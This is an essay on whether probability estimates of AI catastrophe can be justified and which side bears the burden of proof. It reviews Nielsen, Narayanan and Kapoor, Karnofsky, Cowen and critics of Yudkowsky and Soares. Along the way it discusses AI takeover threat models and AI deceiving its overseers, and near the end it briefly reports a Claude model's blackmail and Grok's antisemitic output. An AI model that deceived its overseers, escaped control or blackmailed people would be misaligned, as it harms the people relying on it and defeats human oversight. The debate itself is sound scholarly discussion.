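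In the comments, Nielsen explained that he had written the post to assess what other people said. He wrote that anyone who gives an opinion on whether the singularity will happen implies something about its probability, and that someone who says "It's all nonsense" implies a very low one. This is right if the speaker means that the singularity won't happen, but "nonsense" can also mean that the claim has no clear meaning. One commenter objected, as Carrico had in 2007, that nobody has properly defined intelligence. A critic who makes only this objection has no probability to give.

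The calculation does constrain a critic who makes a forecast. Anyone who puts p(C) below one in a thousand must put at least one of the three steps below 0.1, and anyone who puts it below one in a million must put at least one below 0.01. Such a critic ought to be able to say which step it is and why, whether or not Nielsen's ranges are right. That answer is more useful than the number because other people can examine the step.

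### What the ranges leave open

Nielsen's lower limits rest on the idea that justifying a very low probability takes deep insight. A commenter asked whether this would make all sorts of "tea-cups in the sky" respectable, since nobody knows enough to rule them out. Nielsen answered by imagining Bertrand Russell's teapot in orbit around Saturn. Very few spacecraft have gone there, their weight limits are tight, and a teapot on board would have shown up whenever the craft manoeuvred. People therefore know enough about this case to justify a low probability.

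But ignorance can also justify a low probability. Somebody who knows nothing about a lottery machine still gives a particular ticket one chance in millions, because it names one outcome among very many. A sceptic in 2011 could have put p(A) at 0.01 without a theory of the brain if human-level AI within a century had been a similarly narrow possibility. It wasn't especially narrow, since it covered any method, any builder and any year up to 2111. Step B is narrower, because it requires the improvement to be both large and fast, so a sceptic can more easily justify a low probability for it in this way.

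An anonymous commenter found a different weakness in Nielsen's method. The method gives every uncertain step a probability range of about 0.1 to 0.9, so the result depends on how many steps one lists. The commenter listed seven main steps, including that civilisation avoids collapse and that someone with access to both the software and the hardware has permission and a motive to combine them. At 0.1 per step, the result is one in ten million, compared with one in ten if the whole singularity counts as a single step.

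Nielsen replied that the probabilities of small steps have to make sense when multiplied back together. The commenter's low figures implied a 99% chance that nobody would get a working AI running, even if somebody could design one. Nielsen thought no reasonable person could believe that, because people have hardly ever kept a significant technology locked away for long. This is a good reply, but it also applies to his own sceptic, who puts the chance of A and B together at 0.01. The 0.1 limits alone don't show whether a reasonable person could believe that figure.

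The wording of the events matters just as much. A reader, Tim Tyler, pointed out that the world will not become "utterly unrecognizable" while the continents are still there. Nielsen agreed that the phrase was too vague, and later said that C meant machines displacing humans as the most intelligent beings on Earth. On that reading, C follows almost automatically from B, so p(C|B) should be close to 1, and the sceptic's minimum rises fivefold, from 0.002 to about 0.01.

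C might also happen without B. Another commenter noted that human-level AI would be software, so people could copy it without educating each copy and run it faster than a brain. That might transform the world even if no machine ever became much cleverer than a person. The full formula therefore needs a second term for the chance of C without B. Suppose a sceptic puts p(B) at 0.01 and p(C|B) at 0.2, which gives Nielsen's 0.002, but also allows a 5% chance that ordinary human-level AI would be enough if B never happens. The total is then 0.002 + 0.99 × 0.05, or about 0.05, which is about 25 times the estimate from the chain alone.

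Nielsen (2025) later made a similar point about danger in *ASI existential risk*, arguing that many people mistakenly dismiss the whole risk because they find it implausible that a superintelligence would escape human control. A doomsday cult could ask an obedient superintelligence to design a virus that spreads like measles and kills like Ebola. A low probability for one route to disaster is therefore weak evidence about the others.

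Events have narrowed the dispute since 2011. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander points out to the psychologist that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been better than the last, and that an OpenAI system has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Alexander expects progress to level off eventually, but sees no compelling argument for putting the limit at any particular point, such as just below human level. He is repeating Nielsen's request for a deep insight, with much better evidence. A p(A) of 0.2 would be very hard to defend now. But someone who has no idea where the limit lies should spread their credence over many positions, including some not far above human level, so most of the disagreement is now about B.

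### Numbers without a derivation

Critics have also demanded numbers from proponents. In 2010 Alexander Kruel posted *What I would like the SIAI to publish* on the discussion site LessWrong, addressed to the Singularity Institute. The institute held that anyone who builds advanced AI without provable safeguards will very probably end the human race, a view the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had named the "Scary Idea". Kruel wanted the institute to state its probabilities and show how it had arrived at them. He also asked how it allowed for the possibility of slow and controllable progress, the costs of delaying AI research, and the disagreement of most AI scientists. He wrote that outsiders cannot reassess an estimate without its variables and formulas.

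In a footnote, Kruel quoted a mailing-list remark from that July in which Anissimov told people to "Stop taking the numbers so damn seriously" and to think in terms of subjective probability distributions. Such a distribution spreads a person's credence over many possibilities. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives one for when AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work: a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

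Anissimov's advice is a sensible way to hold an uncertain belief, but a distribution needs as much justification as a single figure. Alexander gives reasons for his, relying mainly on the growing length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. He also lists what could make progress faster or slower, and leaves some probability that he is wrong about everything. A critic can disagree with a particular part of this reasoning.

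One LessWrong commenter argued that Kruel was asking for the impossible. However finely the institute divided the problem, it could only guess roughly at each part, because there would be no data until the danger had either passed or killed everyone. The commenter added that publishing these guesses would only give hostile readers something to attack. Kruel answered that he did not need figures fit for peer review, only a formula into which people could put their own values. That request seems to me too modest to refuse, and Nielsen published a small formula of this kind soon afterwards.

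Goertzel predicted in the same thread that a full formal argument would support neither the Scary Idea nor complacency, because the uncertainty about each premise would make its conclusion too broad.

When a risk depends on a chain of very uncertain steps, its average can come almost entirely from one combination of probabilities. Suppose each of three independent steps has a probability of either 0.9 or 0.01, with both values equally likely. The average is 0.455 for each step and about 9% for the chain. But the risk is below 1% in seven of the eight possible combinations, and nearly all of the 9% comes from the one in which every step is 0.9. Bates argues on such grounds in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead, and gives a best estimate of 1.6% for the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. A person who has to bet once should still use the average, but the spread is a reason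 to find out which combination is the real one before betting, if there is time.

Yudkowsky listed four statements about dangerous AI and asked the economist Bryan Caplan which of them he denied. One said that, in scenarios more plausible than not, there was a "possibility" of AI gaining capability very rapidly. Caplan objected in 2016 that almost anything is possible in any scenario. He wished Yudkowsky had given an unconditional probability with a time frame, meaning the chance that an event will happen by some date, whether or not something else happens first.

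Yudkowsky agreed at once that only probabilities matter, but he did not give the one Caplan wanted. He said that nobody, including him, knew the year. He recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi had thought useful nuclear power was fifty years away, two years before overseeing the first chain reaction. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to infer his beliefs from his own behaviour, he seemed to be planning for 8 to 40 years. He admitted that the lower figure partly reflected how little he could do in less time.

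He was more definite about takeoff. He would be "pretty shocked" if ordinary life was still going on two years after a machine could pass as human in an unrestricted one-hour test of every ability. That commitment is usable, though conditional. Caplan's request was fair, and it applies to proponents at least as much as to critics. Someone who asks others to give money or change the law because of a forecast has more reason to publish a probability than someone who merely finds the forecast unconvincing.

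A published probability can mean little. One reader of Caplan's post gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements a probability of 50%, multiplied them to get about 6%, and concluded that there was probably nothing to worry about. The 50% figures reflected indecision more than knowledge, and a 6% chance of the world's destruction would be alarming.

### Pascal's scams

In the seventeenth century Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God, because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. The computer scientist Nick Szabo thought some modern movements relied on a finite version of the argument. In *Pascal's Scams* (2012), he warned against belief systems based on hoping for or worrying about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. He confirmed in the comments that he had singularitarians in mind.

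Simple arithmetic favours such movements. A one-in-1,000 chance of winning $1 billion justifies nearly $1 million worth of effort. This reasoning works in a lottery because the odds are known. Outside lotteries, Szabo said, people usually arrive at a low probability because the evidence is poor. Such an estimate might easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand, and multiplying it by large stakes does not make it more reliable. Poor evidence also leaves room for rival claims. A LessWrong reader remarked that Pascal's wager works only if one leaves out Thor and the other gods.

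The first person to answer Szabo on LessWrong called his charge a terrible misrepresentation, because the Singularity Institute had explicitly rejected arguments from tiny probabilities and considered the dangers quite probable. That refutes the charge as Szabo worded it, since someone who puts the risk at 10% may be badly mistaken but is not asking anyone to act on a remote chance.

Other readers applied the small probability to the chance that a donation would change the outcome. They said this was what mattered to a donor, and that the institute would have to succeed where every better-funded organisation failed. A defender replied that nobody had shown the problem to be that hard, and that large consequences are not, just because they are large, unlikely to be within people's influence. Both are right as far as they go. A donor cannot infer from the size of the stakes that a donation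 is likely or unlikely to help, so somebody has to produce evidence about the institute's work.

One participant also questioned whether "quite probable" was any safer than "improbable but vast". The participant argued that people who have to choose between two alternatives without information tend towards even odds, then call that vague feeling a probability. Caplan's reader with the four coin flips did something similar. Szabo's warning about poor evidence therefore applies to large estimates as well as tiny ones.

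### Whether governments can use such numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the most detailed case against using these probabilities to guide policy. They argue that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that nobody can explain where these figures come from. They do not object in principle to assigning probabilities to unique events. They accept extinction forecasts as an academic exercise and think companies may find them helpful.

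Most estimates of risk come from past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, a group that statisticians call the reference class. For human extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people at once as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that no one can learn from these whether superintelligence is possible or whether people could lose control of it.

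A tested theory may be enough to estimate a probability when there are no past cases. No asteroid has ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. They can then use physics to estimate roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that a human-level machine needs about as much computation as a brain, and make further assumptions about how much that is. Even if they are right, these assumptions don't establish whether anyone could control the machine.

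A forecaster with no other support for a probability can still point to a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a record would reveal the mistakes that matter. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%. The second might put a one-in-a-million danger at 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. Yet if the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it takes around a hundred million forecasts before the first is 95% likely to have the better logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy.

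That total depends heavily on how the contest is set up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out and about 100,000 questions are enough. If every question concerns an event with a true probability below 1%, about 1,000 are enough, because the cautious forecaster expects ten of the events to happen and only about five do. A contest about rare events could therefore expose the exaggeration, but it could not show that skill at such questions carries over to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing on this point. Few people would believe someone who announced that aliens would land within a year, even if that person had a fine record of predicting elections.

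Hickman (2024), an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, soon replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities for unique and long-range events can be useful for policy, partly because they make forecasters accountable. Forecasts about AI's progress over the next few years, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour, do create that accountability. But if humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to hold a forecaster to account for having given a low estimate. The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This mostly misses their argument, which is about what justifies a law, not what a probability is.

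In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor went on to say that restricting AI development was unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. The best reply came from a reader who asked how they could be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They also take a more consistent position in the essay, that governments should prefer policies that do some good across the whole range of risk estimates, including the lowest. The same reader accepted this but wanted the policies to work at the high end of the range too.

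### The public use of "p(doom)"

The figure at issue in that exchange is nicknamed "P(doom)", the probability a person assigns to AI causing a catastrophe for the human species, usually extinction. L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, cites the New York Times in tracing the expression to a Boston programmer in 2009. By 2025 executives were quoting their own figures. eWeek's *AI p(doom) Debate* gives 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, and 20% for Elon Musk.

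The term reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with humanity's future. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the company, then wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. Others responded with their own numbers. In *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist described a "bidding war" that created an illusion of precision, but accepted the numbers as statements of personal confidence.

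Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compared the exchange to a late-night conversation in a student dormitory and said that nobody has a framework for assigning such probabilities. But it warned critics on the left against dismissing the danger as company propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor republished their essay in 2026 with a new preface. The new version says that talk of p(doom) drives public debate and policy attention more than ever, and that the estimates are no more rigorous than they were in 2024. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead.

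The economist Tim Harford wondered whether trading estimates is a good way to start a serious conversation or to avoid one. His *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) recalls a maker of mainframe computers that carefully forecast world demand for computing power. The company had not thought about whether customers would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, so even an accurate forecast would have been little help.

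A person's probability of doom, or p(doom), is hard to interpret, largely because "doom" has no fixed meaning. The podcaster Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, asked Prakash Narayanan, a technology commentator and not the Princeton computer scientist, for his p(doom) by 2050. Narayanan answered "literally zero", which Shapira places outside the "sane zone" in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. Yet Narayanan also gave a 5% chance that by 2050 every human body will have been discarded in favour of silicon. Many people would call that doom, so someone with the same expectations as Narayanan might give a p(doom) of 5%.

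Forecasters can make vague predictions more precise by defining the outcomes. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, in which AI systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of specified sizes, starting at a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can check the forecasts of smaller losses, which may help them judge the forecasts of larger ones.

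One clear advantage of a published probability is that other people can see it change. The economist Noah Smith raised his tenfold in 2026 and explained why on Shapira's podcast, in the episode *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!* Someone who moves from one in a thousand to one in a hundred could call the danger "very unlikely" both times, and nobody would notice the change. Smith also told Shapira that people worried about AI had failed in Washington because they talk to policymakers as if they were on LessWrong. So a probability may help two people locate a disagreement but still be a poor way to persuade policymakers.

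Shapira also has a method that needs no numbers. His "Doom Train" is a list of the claims that lead to a high p(doom), and each claim is a stop where a passenger who rejects it may get off. Shapira's *Where Do YOU Get Off the Doom Train?* describes how an audience of forecasters and AI researchers worked through eleven stops at a 2026 conference. One passenger might get off because they think AI cannot go far beyond human intelligence, and another because they think its abilities will rise at a manageable pace. The method identifies the step a critic finds weak, which is the most useful result of Nielsen's calculation, and it works with people who would never agree to put a probability on that step.

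By then, Nielsen himself objected to the number. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) still took the danger very seriously but called "probability of doom" a badly misleading concept, because the outcome depends on choices that people can make. He had heard employees of AI companies use the term fatalistically, as if their own work did not affect the probability. Stating which choices an estimate assumes fixes this problem. For example, a doctor can tell a smoker his chance of lung cancer if he keeps smoking and his chance if he stops, and he can use the difference to decide whether to quit.

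Caplan's unconditional probability does not show that difference. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, one of Hanania's readers observed that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to ban or curb the technology. It would be a mistake to cite their low figures as a reason for governments to do nothing.

For policy, then, it makes sense to start by working out how high the risk would have to be for a measure to be worthwhile, as a doctoral researcher proposed in a comment on the newsletter of the AI critic Gary Marcus. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 billion and remove a tenth of the risk of a disaster costing $100 trillion. The rule pays for itself if the probability of the disaster is above 0.5%. People who put it at 2% and at 17% can stop arguing about the number, since both should support the rule. A critic who opposes the rule because they think the danger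 is too remote is committed to a figure below 0.5% and owes the public a reason for it, just as the rule's supporters owe a reason for a higher one. But a critic who thinks the rule would remove only a thousandth of the risk can oppose it even if they put the probability of disaster at 17%.

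## Which side has to prove its case

The supporters and opponents of an AI safety rule may both lack good reasons for their estimates of the risk, but somebody still has to decide what to do in the meantime. A burden of proof is a way of deciding. It requires one side to supply evidence and lets the other withhold belief until then. In a criminal court the prosecution has the burden, so the defendant is acquitted if the prosecution fails to prove its case. A company that wants to sell a new medicine has the burden itself and cannot sell the medicine until it meets that burden.

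Courts and drug regulators have written rules about which side has to prove its case, but people who argue about superintelligence have none, and each side tends to treat its own view as the default. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander's blog, called this "null hypothesis football". One side assumes the risk is zero until someone shows otherwise, and the other assumes AI is dangerous until someone shows it is safe.

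### Distant forecasts

Critics usually start from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and that whoever makes the claim has to supply it. Carrico relied on this principle when he told futurists to convince mainstream scientists first. The essayist Freddie deBoer, in *The AI Doomer Scenario Relies on a Key Event*, applies it to each step in the scenario where a superintelligent machine destroys humanity. AI would have to become able to improve itself, reach superintelligence that way, acquire intentions of its own and then want to destroy us. He objects that public discussion treats all of this as inevitable on very little evidence.

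Proponents often reply by asking what is wrong with their argument, as if a critic who can't find a mistake ought to accept the conclusion. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, explained why that doesn't follow. He thought the vision in Kurzweil's book was compatible with all known laws of physics. But he argued that the further off a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way an unexpected reason it was the wrong goal. The "argument from absence of counterarguments" is therefore weaker for forecasts about the more distant future. He applied the same standard to his own field, and said he had never assumed that anyone could build a quantum computer.

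Suppose, for illustration, that researchers have a 10% chance of discovering a fatal flaw in a plan in any given decade. A plan that takes one decade has a 90% chance of surviving. One that takes ten decades has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰), and one that takes thirty has about a 4% chance. A critic of the longest plan is therefore right to bet against it, even without being able to name the flaw.

However, Aaronson's point depends on how far away human-level AI is. If forced to guess in 2008, he would have said many centuries or even millennia. AI has since advanced much faster than that guess suggested. Many proponents now expect superintelligence within years, and his argument does little to counter a forecast for 2030.

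Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was confusing ignorance of how to build AI with knowledge that it was far away. He wrote that flight and atomic energy had still looked fifty years off or impossible when they were five years off. But he chose only technologies that succeeded. Practical fusion power has looked a few decades off since the 1950s, and the pessimists about it have been right so far. Still, his examples show that how hard a technology seems is a poor guide to when it will arrive. Someone who can't foresee the obstacles to a distant goal may not foresee the shortcuts either, and another commenter, Michael Vassar, thought that Aaronson's guess of millennia came close to contradicting his own warning about such goals.

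### How extraordinary the claim is

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then joint head of the large grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but denied that this one is as extraordinary as it looks. By "transformative AI" he meant AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future. He put the chance of something close to it at more than 10% by 2036 and about 50% by 2060.

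Karnofsky expected readers to find this too wild to believe, and he thought that reaction usually rested on a simple outside view. For example, few startups become anything like Google, so a founder who says hers will be the next Google starts from a low probability and bears the burden of supplying enough evidence to overcome it.

One way to estimate a starting probability for AI uses little more than the number of years people have spent trying. Under an old rule of Laplace's, the chance of success in the next year after n years of failure is 1/(n + 2), so the chance of success within the next m years is m/(n + 1 + m). Researchers began trying in 1956, so by 2021 they had failed for 65 years, and the rule gives a chance of 15/81, or about 19%, that they succeed by 2036. If they had failed for a thousand years, it would give about 1.5%. A more careful analysis by Karnofsky's own organisation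 put the chance of artificial general intelligence by 2036 at between 1% and 18%, with a best guess of 8%.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of evidence needed to raise a starting probability to a higher one. To get from 8% to 10%, a proponent needs evidence only about 1.3 times as likely if such AI is coming as if it is not. But Karnofsky also gave a 15% to 30% chance that this is the most important century in human history, starting from about one in a thousand. For that claim, the evidence would have to be roughly 180 to 430 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. He acknowledged that this left him with a burden of proof. One reader advised him to concentrate on the claim that AI will be a very big change, because whether anything bigger comes later has little effect on what people should do now. This is good advice for proponents generally, because the smaller claim is much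 easier to support.

People can also disagree about the starting estimate of risk. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander observes that humans have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none of them killed everybody, which suggests a risk near 0%. But he also says that more intelligent species in the human family have replaced their predecessors about a dozen times, and the predecessors died out each time, which suggests a risk near 100%. LessWrong users call trading such comparisons "reference class tennis".

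Alexander was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee where a radical new technology will lead, just as nobody foresaw the effects of the printing press. Cowen called extinction by AI a distant possibility, like every other imaginable future, and thought society should go ahead with AI. Alexander paraphrased this as "the situation is completely uncertain, therefore it'll be fine". He wrote that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth, nobody would take the lack of data on alien starships as a reason to put the danger at zero.

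Alexander is right that a danger can be unproved without being improbable. But his own rule, that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50%, works no better than the one he attacks. "AI will kill everyone", "AI will make everyone rich" and "AI will change very little" can't each have a probability of 50%. Cowen had also argued for leaning towards optimism. He said that people who speculate for long enough talk themselves into pessimism, because destruction is easier to describe than the many small adjustments by which a society copes. If he is right, they should lower their estimates of the danger somewhat, but the bias does not justify an estimate near zero.

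Karnofsky also said that no field of experts studied when transformative AI would arrive, so there was no consensus for or against his view. Given the stakes, he thought it wrong to ignore the claim until a consensus formed. Waiting for proof is also risky, because the proof may come too late. Some generation will presumably live in the most important century, and he distrusted any way of reasoning that would reliably lead that generation to deny that it did.

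### Which mistake people fear more

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Mark Fisher and John Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, divide the disputants into "transformationalists", who expect advanced AI to transform society, and "skeptics", who doubt it. They then split each camp into strong and weak forms according to its "tolerance for epistemic risk". They do not develop the phrase, but anyone forming a belief risks both accepting something false and missing something true. How much evidence people ask for depends on which of these mistakes they fear more.

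Suppose an engineer finds water seeping through a dam above a town. Two residents had both put the chance of the dam failing this winter at 1%, and both accept that such a leak is five times as likely in a failing dam as in a sound one. By Bayes' rule, both now put the chance of failure at (0.01 × 5) / (0.01 × 5 + 0.99), or about 4.8%. Let F be the harm from a false alarm, where the town evacuates but the dam holds, and let M be the harm from a missed warning. If p is the probability of failure, the town should evacuate when p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

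The first resident thinks a missed warning would be fifty times as bad as a false alarm. Her threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so she has already seen enough evidence and starts packing. The second remembers patients dying on the road during the last evacuation, and he believes most people could get out in time if the dam broke. He thinks the two mistakes would be equally bad, which puts his threshold at 50%, and he asks her to prove that the dam is failing. They agree about the dam itself, and both started from a 1% chance that it was failing, but she needed evidence only about twice as likely from a failing dam as from a sound one, while he needs evidence 99 times as likely.

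Much of the dispute about proof in AI is of this kind. In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), a summary of his interview on the podcast EconTalk, Cowen complains that worriers need a more convincing case and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state. A person who expects the remedy to do lasting harm has good reason to ask for more evidence before adopting it.

The costs affect what people should do, but not how likely the dam is to fail. Someone who denies the danger because they hate the proposed law has confused the two questions, as has someone who thinks extinction is more likely because it would be so terrible. Cheaper measures are also justified at a lower risk. At 4.8%, both residents should want a second gauge on the dam, and funding AI safety research requires much less evidence than halting AI development worldwide. Waiting for better evidence is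 sensible if the dam would give a day's notice before it burst.

Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists bear a heavy burden of proof. They say anyone who believes advanced AI is on the horizon must argue that intelligence does not require biology, that long-run history is a reliable guide, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Kurzweil, who holds the strong form of the view, must be certain of all three. That burden is fair to Kurzweil but too heavy for someone who claims a 10% chance, since that person can doubt that exponential improvement will continue.

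The sceptics' forecasts need support as well. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's most persistent critic, argues that growth levels off, and in 2005 projected that internet use would settle at about 72%. In the United States it is now around 92% and still rising. But Fisher and Severini also identify a harm from false alarms that proponents rarely consider. States and companies that believe advanced AI is inevitable will race to build it first, and that race could bring it about.

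### Cowen's request for a model

Cowen wanted to see a formal model of AI risk. In a 2023 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, he asked the language model GPT-4 to name the leading refereed journal paper that used such a model to show that the risk from advanced AI is fairly high. On EconTalk he said that, as far as he could tell, nobody had produced a single model in twenty years of serious discussion. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* (2023) quotes his comparison with COVID and climate change, where people can inspect the models, decide whether they like them and test them against data.

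Like the formula that Kruel wanted from the Singularity Institute, a model would give critics definite assumptions to dispute. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argued that natural selection probably favours AIs over humans and put the chance of doom above 80%. In response, Cowen asked for a model in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023). He wanted it to include people copying and recommending the AIs that please them, so that early AIs evolve to please. It should also let people offer AIs rewards for good work, as employers do with staff they can't watch all day. Cowen thought both ideas "super-basic" and found little of either in Hendrycks's paper.

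Some readers thought the request premature. One called any mathematical model at this stage "pretense of knowledge", because nobody knew whether present technology leads to human-level AI or what such a machine would want. Another asked how anyone ten million years ago could have modelled the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, and nobody could have predicted the invention of weapons from trends in the data.

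Others replied that models already existed. Several described how fast AI might transform the economy but left out the step in which it kills people. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had covered that step with a chain of premises, much as Nielsen had done for the singularity. One reader built a new model in which AI systems become better aligned with human wishes until they can deceive people better than people can check them, and then alignment collapses. The reader sent it to Cowen, and the two agreed that it was cool but not evidence. A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to show that the assumptions are true. Epidemic models become credible when they fit data on infections, and there are no comparable data on superintelligence.

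In October 2023 Cowen found a paper closer to what he wanted. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) describes an economy in which profit-seeking firms use AI to automate production, including the production of more AI. Machines that distort production in favour of machines can then displace those that serve people efficiently. Unless the AI systems are perfectly transparent, the only stable outcome under competition leaves human consumption catastrophically low.

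"We finally have a model of some of these claims", Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and listed the assumptions he would change. Rising costs might limit how much the machines multiply. People might use contracts in addition to destroying the rogue machines they catch. Rogue machines might also multiply at the expense of other machines instead of humans. The model produced no probability, but it made the disagreement short and specific, as Cowen had hoped.

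His other request, for journal papers, is harder to meet than it sounds. One growth economist reported that journals had rejected a co-written paper on existential risk from AI seven times without sending it to referees, although conference audiences had received it well. This is only one paper, and the editors may have had good reasons. But Fisher and Severini also hold academics partly responsible for the low standard of the debate, because academics dismissed questions about long-run technological change and left others to argue about them. If a discipline won't referee papers on a subject, it can't treat the lack of refereed papers as evidence against that subject.

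In 2025 the widely read forecast *AI 2027* predicted superintelligence within a few years. The blogger titotal examined its model and found that the forecasters gave about a 40% probability to a growth curve that reaches infinity within a couple of years from any starting point. Titotal also found that a simple alternative curve fitted the historical data equally well but gave drastically different predictions. In Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025), Cowen took the episode as vindication of his call for peer review and formal modelling.

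The episode is clearer support for formal modelling than for journals. Titotal could find the faults because the forecasters had published a model, and no journal was involved. The blogger dynomight, in *Thoughts on the AI 2027 discourse*, suggests that it made sense for authors to do most of the checking when print was scarce, but that it is now time to try other arrangements. A commenter replied that machine learning already works much as dynomight would like, and that it works worse than the rest of computer science. A practical reason for checking first is that many people who read a striking forecast never see the technical rebuttal.

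Cowen does not always meet his own standard. In Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* (2026), he argues that the selection pressures on AI models are relatively benign, except that armies will pay for models that are good at killing. He makes this argument in words, as Hendrycks did. He can fairly say that he is claiming less and not asking anyone to stop anything, but verbal arguments should meet the same standard whether they reassure or alarm. He also accepts that AI may become very powerful. According to the Cato Institute, he and hundreds of others signed a statement in 2026 that this may happen radically within ten years.

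That August, in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen proposed another test. He argued that people who fear disaster should buy put options, contracts that pay out if share prices fall far enough. The journalist Tom Chivers had objected that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it would kill everyone, and that betting against the market would be useless either way. Cowen answered that most bad scenarios include earlier catastrophes that would make the options pay out. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), Matthew Yglesias added that the investment advice he had received from people worried about AI safety was mostly optimistic, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

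An option that pays twenty times its price if the market crashes before it expires is a good bet, on average, only if the chance of such a crash exceeds 5%. Someone who expects a series of worsening disasters therefore has reason to consider buying some. Someone who expects the end to come without warning has no reason to buy them, but may be just as sincere. The test can show whether a person expects a crash, but not whether that person is right.

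### What could count against the prediction

deBoer has another objection, that the singularity is too undefined to test. Nobody has set criteria for recognising runaway AI when it happens, he says, so nobody can ever show that a prediction of it was wrong. This is true of the vaguest predictions. "There will be a singularity some day" is a claim that no amount of waiting can refute, although one event could confirm it. A date and a description make a prediction testable, and Vinge will soon be right or wrong about 2030. Parts of the process are also measurable while the whole remains vague, including how much AI research AI does.

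Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu make a more detailed charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three run Mechanize, a company that builds AI to automate work, and would lose a great deal from the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. That is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it does not show that the argument is wrong.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) complains that the AI safety community has no standard argument to respond to, so it addresses the book as the nearest thing to a canonical text. The lack of a standard argument does make a critic's work harder, because a defender can always say the critic refuted the wrong version. One reader called the book's claim about alien preferences a red herring, arguing that a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would also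 be dangerous. The reader wished the paper had strengthened the book's argument before refuting it.

The book's central claim is that training does not give an AI the motives its makers intend. Natural selection favoured humans who reproduced, but humans also came to like ice cream. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will similarly produce AIs with strange preferences, and that once these AIs are powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. Barnett and colleagues object that the book supports this argument with parables. The chapter that makes the main argument has about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an invented company training an invented AI, but almost no research on real systems.

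Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that also makes predictions about weaker systems, so that people can test it now. They agree that it would be unreasonable to ask for evidence from an unfriendly superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence in an online appendix, where they list six kinds of misbehaviour that they say a theory of alien drives predicts. These include blackmail by one of Anthropic's Claude models and the antisemitism of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and antisemitism are thoroughly human. But humans behave in so many ways that a theory of "human drives" is about as hard to refute as a theory of alien ones.

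Yudkowsky and Soares also say that friendly behaviour proves little, because companies train their chatbots to sound friendly whatever their actual motives. The three founders reply that a colleague who brings cookies to the office might likewise be planning to poison everyone. But people trust the colleague because they know a lot about colleagues, and because nobody trained this one to seem generous. This weakens the comparison, but there is a good point behind it: if misbehaviour makes alien motives more probable, good behaviour must make them less probable.

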